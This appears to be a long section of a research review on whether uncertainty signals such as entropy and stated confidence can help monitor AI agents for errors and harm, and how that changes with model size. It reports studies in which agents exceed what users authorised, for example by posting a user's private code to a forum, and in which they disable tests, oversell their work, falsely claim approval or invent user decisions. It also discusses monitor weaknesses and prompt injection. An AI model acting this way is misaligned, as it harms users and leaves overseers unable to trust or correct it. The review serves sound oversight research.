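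### Going beyond what the user allowed

Unauthorised actions help distinguish harm from failure, because an agent can exceed its authorisation while doing its job well. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code there from the user's account, then reports the correct fix.

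Each of the 286 tasks has completion criteria and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort and in the same harness. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

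Task success and overstepping were almost unrelated. Agents overstepped in 19% of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task and in about 20% of the other 537. Even a signal that predicted completion perfectly would therefore predict oversteps no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Evidence that a signal predicts task success thus doesn't show that it predicts oversteps. This result is a much stronger reason for doubt than the invented invoice case because it comes from thousands of runs by current models. Uncertainty could still be linked to overstepping, because an agent might show doubt about its authority and still complete the task.

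Direct harm didn't explain the oversteps either. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action caused direct harm to safety or privacy, agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when it did and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be chance. In another 87 pairs, ordinary pressures led to more oversteps (23.5%) than instructions planted by an attacker (17.6%). A detector that looked only for attacks or only for damage would therefore miss many unauthorised actions.

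Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The link remained after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may be a sign of useful doubt about what the user allows. But about three quarters of oversteps happened in runs where the agent had asked nothing beforehand, and the comparison can't show whether asking prevented any oversteps.

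Zhang, Li and colleagues report no uncertainty scores. They ran 30 of the tasks three times in each setting to check that the results were stable, not to test whether disagreement between runs predicted oversteps. Their labels also cover only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so the real rate of overstepping in these runs may be higher.

Benchmarks put agents in situations that invite oversteps, so agents could overstep at quite a different rate in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. The research organisation Transluce used language models to search the transcripts for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens tests or reviews without permission, and overselling, in which it makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is.

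In the public SWE-chat dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. These last cases are the clearest match in real use for the AURA-Eval agents that named a risk and went ahead.

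The instructions given to the judges show why confidence is a poor guide to these behaviours. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent oversells if, for example, it reasons that it could not verify something and then reports that it works. As with Epoch AI's research agents, the doubt appears in the transcript but not in the report. Honest mistakes don't count as severe, so there is no obvious reason to expect a signal that detects them to detect the severe cases.

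In one example session from the instructions, an agent had to interview a user about a project, but the tool for asking questions was broken. All 16 questions returned empty answers. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a specific choice. It then saved a list of these invented decisions for other agents to follow. An agent that doubted the empty answers could have stopped after the first, but this one expressed no doubt in anything it wrote.

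Transluce's figures come from judgements of transcripts, not from token probabilities, repeated samples or confidence scores. They show that agents sometimes recognise a rule and break it, but not whether the agents' probabilities were different in those cases.

### Direct tests against harm labels

Very few experiments compare uncertainty with harm directly. Research on agents mostly uses correctness labels. Bhandari and Lingthep, for example, compared entropy, log-probability and self-consistency as detectors of tool errors. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) states that its uncertainty scores classify whether a finished run succeeded, which doesn't establish that acting on them during a run would prevent harm. Several of the scores transferred unreliably, and some were negatively correlated with success. Relying on them without first testing them on the relevant model and task could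 therefore let through confident but wrong changes to data.

The closest test of token uncertainty against harm concerns chat replies rather than tool calls. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, made 1,000 attempts to trick four models into giving harmful answers and measured the average entropy per token in the replies:

| Model | Safe replies | Harmful replies | Difference |
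|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.37 |

Harmful replies had higher entropy in all four models. If entropy were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, these differences would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.66 to 0.76, similar to the values for predicting wrong tool calls. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which makes refusals highly predictable. They reason that a harmful reply goes against that training, so the model's next-word probabilities are more spread out.

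That would be encouraging for monitoring if it carried over to agents, but the comparison was easy because the safe replies were mostly refusals, which tend to use the same few phrases. A harmless recipe or story might have just as much entropy as a harmful reply. An operator watching an agent has to tell harmful tool calls from harmless ones, and neither are refusals. Tool calls also tend to have low entropy whether or not they do harm.

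The limited evidence from agents shows that harmful actions can accompany low uncertainty. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue et al., 2026) tracked token entropy in an agent running on Qwen2.5-14B and found that it fell steadily as the agent carried out potentially harmful actions. When a separate safety model commented on unsafe calls before execution, entropy rose and the agent took fewer harmful actions. Mou and colleagues interpret the fall as overconfidence, but entropy might also fall during harmless runs, as the context fills up and the next step becomes easier to predict. They report no comparison with harmless runs and no AUROC, so the result does not establish that low entropy is a warning of harm.

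Deception has no consistent effect on uncertainty either. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that instructing models to state falsehoods raised token uncertainty in some models and lowered it in others. A threshold that flagged one model's falsehoods could therefore miss another's.

There is some indirect evidence that agents' uncertainty overlaps with harmful actions. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) made agents safer by telling them to quit when they lacked confidence, though this instruction could also have made them more cautious in general. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that unauthorised actions can be predicted from models' internal states, which may contain information that output probabilities lack.

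A direct test would need harm labels for individual calls and token probabilities from the model that made them, and some of the available data can't supply both. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) labels risky steps in 596 runs and excludes ordinary bugs with no serious consequences. Its examples include an agent that books a hotel when the user only wanted a comparison, and one that transfers money without confirming the recipient. But most of the risky runs were made by having a language model rewrite safe runs to include failures. No agent chose those risky steps while doing the task, so their token probabilities would be weak evidence of an agent's uncertainty.

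The labels from Mou and colleagues are more promising. The team marked 7,188 steps from three safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm and AgentDojo, as safe, unsafe or, for two of the benchmarks, controversial; 1,633 were clearly unsafe. Some of the runs came from an open model, Qwen3-30B, so researchers could recompute its token probabilities for each call and measure how well those probabilities separate unsafe steps from safe ones. Researchers could also exclude steps that were simply mistakes to see whether any of the signal remained.

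## Whether the signal weakens in larger models

The experiments described so far mostly compared signals, tasks or ways of asking a question, not model sizes. When they did include models of different sizes, those models usually came from different companies too. The experiments therefore don't show whether a signal that works at 7 billion parameters still works at a trillion.

### The early expectation

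Early evidence suggested that the signal would improve with size. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same architecture and had trained on the same amount of text, so they differed almost only in size. The larger models were better calibrated on a large collection of multiple-choice questions, provided they could see the lettered options before choosing.

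The researchers then had the models judge their own answers to open questions, including trivia, arithmetic and short programming problems. A model answered a question several times, saw those answers, and judged whether one of them was true. The researchers took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Larger models were better at judging their answers, and Kadavath and colleagues suggested that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them. If the same held for agents, larger models would be better at judging their own tool calls.

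This may not carry over to agents. Much of the evidence concerns calibration rather than ranking, and showing the models more worked examples also mainly improved calibration. The four models were also trained only to predict text, while today's agents run on models with a great deal of further training from human feedback. Versions with that kind of training looked miscalibrated until their probabilities were rescaled.

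Later studies of question answering have found either some improvement with size or little change. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes a score that compares how often hedging and verification appear in a model's reasoning. The score's AUROC rose from 0.77 for Qwen3-4B to 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B. The AUROC of stated confidence also generally rose with size, while that of semantic entropy followed a less regular pattern. The smallest and largest models came from different developers, so size may not fully explain these differences.

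*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared twelve models that process both images and text. AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 across the models, and size, family and generation had little effect. The choice of estimation method mattered more, with AUROC ranging from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods. Coverage, the share of questions a model can answer within a fixed error limit, varied much more across the models, from 0.20 to 0.61. This fits Yona and colleagues' argument that better models know more facts but are not much better at recognising which of their answers are wrong. An operator can accept more answers from a better model simply because more of them are right.

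In the coding tests by Barkan and colleagues, only the Claude models ranked tasks better as they became more capable. None of these results shows that the signal generally weakens with size, but they don't cover the token probabilities of tool calls.

### What a fair comparison needs

AUROC can fall between a small model and a large one for reasons unrelated to size. The models compared should come from one family and have had the same kind of training, like the four that Kadavath and colleagues tested, to rule out as many of these reasons as possible. Comparing models from different companies mixes the effect of size with differences in data, architecture and later training.

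The tasks and prompts should also be the same for every model. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) gave 80 models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, the same benchmark of ordinary questions through one prompt template. Keeping conditions the same is harder with agents, because two agents that start on the same task face different decisions and make different calls once one of them opens a different file.

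Measuring the signal precisely also requires enough mistakes from each model, so it is harder to tell whether the signal has faded when the larger model makes few. Suppose a small model gets 200 of 1,000 calls wrong and the signal's AUROC is 0.80. By a standard approximation that treats the calls as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 0.04 either way. If a larger model gets only 20 of 1,000 calls wrong, the margin grows to about 0.12.

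The comparison has to account for difficulty, because a larger model makes fewer mistakes and a different mix of them. Suppose a small model makes six calls. The three wrong ones have risk scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the three right ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A larger model gets the calls that scored 0.9 and 0.8 right and gives each a score of 0.1, while the other four calls keep the same results and scores. Its only wrong call now scores higher than four of the five right ones, so AUROC falls to 0.80.

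The signal did not get worse on any of the four calls whose outcome stayed the same, and AUROC on those four is 0.67 for both models. Researchers could therefore compare models of different sizes on the calls that both get right or both get wrong, though this leaves fewer errors to work with. They could also group tasks by difficulty and compare the models within each group. The overall AUROC still matters to an operator, because a monitor has to catch whatever mistakes the larger model makes.

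### Two sizes on AgentDojo

Bhandari and Lingthep come closest to comparing model sizes on an agent's tool calls. They ran Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.6V-Flash, on 96 AgentDojo tasks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. They tested each model under benign conditions and under three kinds of attack: prompt injection, system override and tool poisoning.

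The researchers tested disagreement among samples, the average entropy and negative log-probability of a call's tokens, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state just before a call begins. They trained the probe only on benign runs and tested it on tasks left out of its training.

The table shows how each signal's AUROC changed from the 7-billion to the 14-billion model:

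| Condition | Entropy | Negative log-probability | Disagreement among samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.799 → 0.736 | 0.796 → 0.729 | 0.704 → 0.677 | 0.621 → 0.695 |
| Prompt injection | 0.819 → 0.763 | 0.819 → 0.759 | 0.750 → 0.718 | 0.642 → 0.702 |
| System override | 0.782 → 0.758 | 0.777 → 0.744 | 0.645 → 0.730 | 0.575 → 0.431 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.799 → 0.759 | 0.796 → 0.756 | 0.726 → 0.673 | 0.642 → 0.731 |

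Entropy and log-probability were weaker signals in the larger model under every condition. Disagreement among samples was also less informative in three conditions, but more informative under system override.

The probe, by contrast, improved in three conditions in the larger model, and on benign tasks the gap between it and entropy shrank from 0.18 to 0.04. Under system override, however, it did worse than chance, so it usually scored wrong calls as safer than right ones. One signal can therefore weaken in a larger model while another improves.

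Entropy and log-probability both predicted risky actions less well in the larger model in all four conditions. These eight falls are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because the two signals are closely related and all four conditions use the same two models and the same tasks.

Bhandari and Lingthep did not test whether the fall was statistically significant. Their tests compared the probe with the other signals within each model. Only six of the 72 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for the 14-billion-parameter model under system override, where the probe did worse than the other three signals. A bootstrap analysis that resampled the tasks found 22 differences whose intervals excluded zero, but it also compared signals within each model.

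A rough calculation suggests that the 0.063 fall in entropy's AUROC could be due to chance. The benign comparison includes 315 calls from the smaller model and 337 from the larger one. If about half the calls were wrong and all were independent, the standard error of the difference in AUROC would be about 0.04, so the fall is less than two standard errors. Calls within one task are probably related, which would increase the uncertainty, but both models worked on the same tasks, which could reduce it. Resampling whole tasks and recalculating the difference between the two models would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

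The GLM results are another reason for caution. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.711 to 0.733 for GLM, lower than for either Qwen model in every condition. Switching families at nearly the same size, from Qwen at 7 billion parameters to GLM at 9 billion, changed the AUROC more in every condition than doubling the size of Qwen did.

Bhandari and Lingthep also report average precision, which summarises what share of flagged calls are really wrong across different alarm thresholds. For entropy on benign tasks, it fell from 0.916 in the smaller Qwen model to 0.793 in the larger one, a much bigger drop than in AUROC. But average precision also depends on the share of all calls that are wrong. GLM had a lower AUROC than the larger Qwen model but a higher average precision, 0.850, which suggests that it made more mistakes. Much of the fall between the Qwen models may likewise reflect fewer mistakes by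 the larger one. Even so, an operator would find that more of the larger model's alarms were false.

The study's size comparison has clear strengths, since the two Qwen models belong to the same family and generation and faced the same tasks under the same settings. But the researchers did not control for difficulty, and the comparison of signals leaves out steps where a model failed to make a required call. Two sizes also can't show whether a change continues at larger sizes. Even the larger model is small by current standards, and the Qwen2.5 family dates from 2024.

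### Research agents with up to a trillion parameters

Li and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes, from 27 billion parameters to a trillion. The table shows AUROC for predicting wrong answers on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood of the tokens, so it ranks steps in the same order as that average. Maximum token entropy is the entropy at the most uncertain token in the whole run.

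| Model | Total parameters, billions | Active parameters, billions | Perplexity, last step | Stated confidence, last step | Maximum token entropy | Average entropy over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 0.842 | 0.921 | 0.717 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 | 32 | 0.816 | 0.915 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 | 37 | 0.745 | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.376 |
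| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.575 | 0.794 | 0.761 | 0.435 |

Last-step perplexity appears to weaken sharply as a predictor in larger models. It is a good predictor for the two smallest models but only slightly better than chance for the largest. Each model attempted 200 questions eight times, so random variation is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Stated confidence stayed above 0.90 for the first four models but fell to 0.79 for Kimi. Maximum token entropy did not fall, and was highest for Kimi.

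But size is a poor explanation for this pattern. The five models come from four developers, who used different training data and methods. Four of the models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. The 122-billion-parameter model uses 10 billion at a time, fewer than the 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters. The number of active parameters doesn't explain the drop either, because GLM-4.7 and Kimi each use 32 billion but have perplexity AUROCs of 0.816 and 0.575.

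The other two benchmarks show a different pattern. Averaged over all three, the AUROC for last-step perplexity rises from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.74 in the next and 0.77 in GLM-4.7, then drops to 0.57 in DeepSeek and 0.55 in the largest model. The drop looks more like a difference between those two developers' models than a gradual effect of size, though an effect that appears only in very large models could also explain it.

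Average entropy over the run separates the smaller and larger models even more sharply. Its AUROC was above 0.58 on every benchmark for the three smaller models but below 0.5 on every benchmark for DeepSeek and Kimi, so in those two the signal reversed rather than faded. DeepSeek's AUROC on the Chinese version of BrowseComp was 0.27, so an operator who knew about the reversal could flag low entropy instead and get 0.73. But an operator who set up the monitor on one of the smaller models and then used it on DeepSeek would flag the wrong runs.

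The size comparison also depends on when the agent states its confidence. Averaged over the benchmarks, Kimi had the lowest AUROC at the end of longer runs (0.82, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for the others) but the highest halfway through (0.67, compared with 0.56 to 0.59). Kimi was the most accurate agent, with a success rate of 62%. The models in between followed no steady order by size or success rate, and Li and colleagues conclude that their comparison does not establish a systematic relationship between early prediction and scale.

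The two Qwen3.5 models are the only pair from the same family, and they show little sign that the signal weakens with size. On BrowseComp, perplexity was a slightly better signal for the 122-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one, and stated confidence was slightly worse. On the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, confidence stated halfway through had an AUROC of 0.78 for the larger model and 0.66 for the smaller one. But the larger model does less computation per token and had a slightly lower success rate on the research tasks, so it isn't clearly the more capable of the two.

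This study has more runs and a wider range of model sizes than the AgentDojo study, but its models are much less closely matched. Li and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty only for GLM-4.7, to study changes during a run. The results show that an operator should retest a signal before moving a monitor to a larger model, but not that the larger number of parameters caused the signal to weaken.

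### Larger models leave fewer errors to study

The function-calling tests by Ye and colleagues included three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They are useful for comparing sizes because every model answered the same single requests, so different routes through a task could not affect the results. However, the tests were used to compare methods, and Ye and colleagues did not test for statistical significance in how a signal changed with size.

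What did change a great deal was the number of needless calls on the 240 requests that the available function could not satisfy:

| Model | Needless calls | Share of 240 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 215 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 85 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59 | 25% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 37 | 15% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models were much better at avoiding needless calls, but training evidently matters as well as size. The newer Qwen3 model did even better with only 4 billion parameters, while the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model made 102 needless calls, more than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

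Because of these differences, a change in AUROC between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models could reflect a different mix of errors rather than a change in the signal. A test that includes the impossible requests contains 215 needless calls from the smallest model and 59 from the largest, so the smallest model's AUROC depends much more on how well the signal detects this kind of mistake.

Even the answerable requests may be too few to detect a small decline. On the roughly 1,000 combined requests, the standard error of one model's AUROC averaged 0.025 for the sum of the negative log-likelihoods. If the errors for two models were independent, their AUROCs would have to differ by about 0.07 for the difference to be significant. On the separate tasks, with 200 to 400 requests each, the gap would have to be 0.12 to 0.18. A drop like the one between the two Qwen models on AgentDojo could therefore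 go undetected in any of these tests.

With exact-string semantic entropy, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC was slightly above the average for all eight models. The signal therefore shows no sign of weakening at the top of the Qwen2.5 range, but the difference is small and this is a single result.

### Do more capable agents know when not to act?

A fading signal might matter less if larger models were better at stopping themselves. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could tell when to act and when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory documents, which means the agent should refuse or ask a question.

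An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should act, but held back correctly in only 59% of those where they should not.

Being good at the task did not make a model better at stopping when it should. Within each model, success on one version of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. The rate of correctly holding back rose by 13 percentage points in later Claude models and 22 in later Gemini models, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at holding back.

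Some agents stopped too late. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Agents carried out the forbidden action or delivered the forbidden result, then claimed to have refused, in 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back. GPT-5.1 did this in 10% of the runs on tasks that involved changing something.

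As in the AURA-Eval tests, agents often went ahead even though they had information that should have stopped them. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, agents had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of their failures. They were also no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

Liu and colleagues conclude that greater scale alone will not solve the problem. Their results support a slightly different conclusion, that models can get better at tasks without getting better at judging when to stop. Many of the models have no published size, and they differ in training and in the software that runs them. Where sizes are known, the larger model did not always do better. In the same software, GPT-OSS-120B passed 46% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V3.2, with more than five times as many parameters, passed 41%. The Claude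 models did improve from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, usually assumed to be their order of size. But neither comparison isolates size, because the first two models differ in training and the three Claude models belong to successive generations.

The benchmark does not measure uncertainty signals either. An agent may decide to cancel the flight despite high entropy, in which case a monitor could still stop it. Recording the open models' token probabilities on these pairs would show whether the signal remains useful when the agent does not stop on its own.

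### Harm and longer size ranges

None of these comparisons shows whether a signal for harmful tool calls weakens as models get larger. The closest evidence comes from chat tests by Shen and colleagues. The entropy gap between harmful and safe replies was wider in the larger of the two Llama models but narrower in the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models, so the results give no basis for predicting what would happen in a much larger model.

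A better test of size is possible with existing open models. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) ran such a test on a different ability, discovering a useful tool without being told about it. In one experiment, agents had to do long division, either by hand or by trying unlabelled tools, one of which would give the answer. The experiment covered six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, six sizes of Qwen3 and four of Qwen3.5. All the models faced the same kinds of tasks, with extended reasoning switched off in those that had it.

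Larger models were often less likely to recognise an opportunity to use a tool, even though they were generally more successful in a related game. This isn't direct evidence about uncertainty, but it shows that one part of an agent's behaviour can get worse with size while overall performance improves. The same design could test uncertainty signals if researchers recorded the probabilities of each tool call and labelled mistakes and harm separately. By the same approximation as before, they would need about 1,000 calls per model, half of them wrong, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.06 drop in AUROC. They would need more if calls within a task are correlated.

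Researchers need to test several model sizes because a trend may not continue as models grow. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues point to earlier research on tasks where larger models did worse, though in most of those tasks performance began to improve again in the very largest models. Even if the decline from 7 to 14 billion parameters is real, it could therefore continue, or it could level off or reverse long before a trillion.

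## Why larger models may fail with more confidence

The size comparisons don't settle whether uncertainty becomes a weaker warning in larger models, but there are several reasons why it might, all of which concern mistakes rather than harm. The consequences for an operator depend on the reason. If larger models mainly stop making the mistakes that smaller models make when unsure, the operator is better off even with a weaker warning. If training removes signs of doubt, a different training method might restore them.

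### Fewer hesitant mistakes

A model can be visibly unsure about some of its mistakes and as confident about others as it is about its correct calls. Suppose an uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.9 for the hesitant mistakes and 0.5 for the confident ones. If correct calls have the same range of scores in a small model and a larger one, each model's overall AUROC is the average of these two values, weighted by the number of mistakes of each kind:

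| | Hesitant mistakes | Confident mistakes | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80 | 20 | (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.82 |
| Larger model | 10 | 15 | (10 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.5) / 25 = 0.66 |

The larger model makes a quarter as many mistakes, and fewer of both kinds, but the score is much worse at finding them.

A modest drop in the share of mistakes that are hesitant can noticeably lower the AUROC. In this example, the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.4h, where h is that share. Entropy's AUROC on AgentDojo's benign tasks fell from 0.799 to 0.736 between the two Qwen models. To produce that fall in this example, h would have to drop from about 75% to 59%. Bhandari and Lingthep didn't sort mistakes this way, so we can't tell from their results whether that happened.

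There is some direct evidence that the mix of errors changes with model size. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counted wrong answers to science questions from Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while self-consistent errors, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, were about as common or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the total. Mehta's search agents fit this pattern, since consistent failures made up a much larger share of errors for Claude, the most accurate agent, than for Llama.

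Measures of agreement by definition miss self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Token probabilities may catch some of these errors, as with the invented "year" argument in the function-calling tests.

Knowing more facts doesn't prevent all confident mistakes. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly. In one test of a Mistral model, about 20% of these errors were above the threshold for high certainty. High-certainty errors also appeared in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, but this doesn't show that they become more common with size.

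If a changing mix of mistakes were the whole explanation, the score would work equally well in both models on the mistakes they share. A lower AUROC for the larger model on those mistakes would suggest another cause. The explanation also fits poorly with the results of Kadavath and colleagues, whose larger models were better at judging their own answers, though those models hadn't been through the later training that agents get.

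### Rarer mistakes and more false alarms

A monitor can become less useful in a larger model even if its AUROC stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 70% of wrong calls and also flags 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 calls, the results depend heavily on how many are wrong:

| Share of calls that are wrong | Wrong calls caught | Wrong calls missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
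|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 60 | 80 | 64% |
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 99 | 6.6% |

AUROC doesn't change here because it doesn't depend on the share of calls that are wrong. But a reviewer now sees about 14 false alarms for every real mistake flagged, and may stop taking the flags seriously. To keep 64% of flags right when only 1% of calls are wrong, the detector would have to flag about 0.4% of correct calls instead of 10%, while still catching 70% of the wrong ones.

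The second row is still better for the operator, with 3 missed mistakes instead of 60 and about half as many flags to review. However, each review is much less likely to find a mistake.

This effect follows from arithmetic if mistakes become rare, which is still an open question. They probably will in routine payments, but people also give more capable agents harder work. The frontier agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested failed most of their software tasks, so false alarms from a low error rate would not have been the main problem there.

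Serious harm is probably rarer than ordinary error. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the coding sessions in one public dataset. If a detector caught 70% of those sessions and flagged 10% of the rest, only about 12% of the sessions it flagged would involve severe evasion. None of the uncertainty signals discussed so far has been shown to detect harm that well.

A lower error rate can't explain a fall in AUROC from one model to another. The scores or the kinds of mistakes must also have changed.

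### When one mistake makes the next look certain

Language models choose each token based partly on what they have already written. If an agent copies the wrong account number from a bill into its notes, that number becomes the obvious one to use in the payment call. The model may have been unsure when it first wrote the number but can show little uncertainty when it makes the payment.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this effect in long factual answers, using a stronger model as a reference. For each token x that could come next, the disagreement between the two models is

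δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x),

where p is the probability from the model under study and q is the probability from the reference. The average of the squared disagreement, weighted by p, splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

The squared average is the bias, which measures how much the two models differ overall. The variance measures how much that difference varies across the possible tokens.

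For example, a model writing a biography gives one birth year a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05. If the reference model gives the same probabilities, bias and variance are both zero. If the reference gives the second year only 0.0001, the squared bias is about 0.07 and the variance about 1.86, because the models nearly agree about the first year but differ by a factor of 500 on the second. The model's entropy is 0.20 in both cases, so its own probabilities can't show whether the second year is a reasonable alternative or almost certainly false.

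Chakrabarti split the squared disagreement into bias and variance for Qwen3 models writing 58 biographies, with the 32-billion-parameter version as the reference. Both shrank in larger models, but bias shrank faster. As a result, variance, which entropy can't measure directly, made up 31% of the squared disagreement at 1.7 billion parameters and 49% at 14 billion. Part of this change could come from the choice of reference, since the 14-billion model is closer to it in size and belongs to the same family.

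The next experiment tracked the models' probabilities after a fabrication, meaning a claim that a web search did not support. Entropy rose at the fabrication and lost half of that rise within one token, while disagreement with the reference model took three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti found the same pattern with DeepSeek-V3, a reference model from another developer, so the pattern doesn't depend on comparing models from one family.

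Repeated sampling also gave a weaker signal for later errors. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on the first fabrication in a series. There were nearly four times as many of these follow-on fabrications (10,900 compared with 2,858). The averages cover only false claims, so they don't show how far AUROC would fall.

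The evidence that this problem grows with model size is mixed. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Much of that increase comes from the drop in the error rate after true claims, from 74% to 29%. The error rate after false claims also fell, from roughly 80% to 50%. In the semantic entropy test, follow-on errors made up a smaller share of the larger model's fabrications, 69% compared with 86% for the smallest model.

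Chakrabarti also tested whether the variance helps cause later errors. Once the two models disagreed strongly enough, an intervention changed the next-token probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models from three families. The intervention requires running the stronger model alongside, and an operator who has that model might prefer to use it for the task, so the result is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical monitor.

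The experiments cover long factual text, not tool calls, code or extended reasoning. Tool results could weaken the effect in agents, since a rejected account number gives the model a reason to reconsider. But if the wrong account exists and the payment goes through, the effect could remain. Lin and colleagues found that errors by household agents clustered in the same runs. This is consistent with one mistake leading to others, but it could also be because some tasks are harder.

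If this is the main reason for confident failures, a monitor that tracks the most uncertain moment should do better than one that reads only the final call. In Li and colleagues' comparison, maximum token entropy did hold up better than last-step perplexity in the largest research agent. That result doesn't show that the agent's uncertainty peaked at its first mistake, which would be more direct evidence.

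### Training that narrows the choices

Most agents run on models trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Repeating this concentrates probability on fewer choices, which lowers entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring alternatives.

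Lower entropy is harmless if the model has good reasons to be certain. But *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents on tasks with more than 75 tool interactions, found that entropy sometimes dropped sharply while the agents were still well short of their eventual performance. A confident early choice could then determine which person or organisation an agent investigated for the rest of the task. After such a drop, *Long-MDR* restored an earlier version of the model and resumed training with a stronger reward for entropy and smaller updates.

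The closest test on tool use comes from Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for information and admitting that it couldn't help. They then compared the perplexity of right and wrong decisions. Their measure of overlap divides the area that the two distributions share by the total area they cover, so 0% means complete separation and 100% means none:

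| Model | Overlap | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.50% | 69.4% |
| After standard reinforcement learning | 70.21% | 72.5% |
| After training with the new reward, TRUST | 35.29% | 80.8% |

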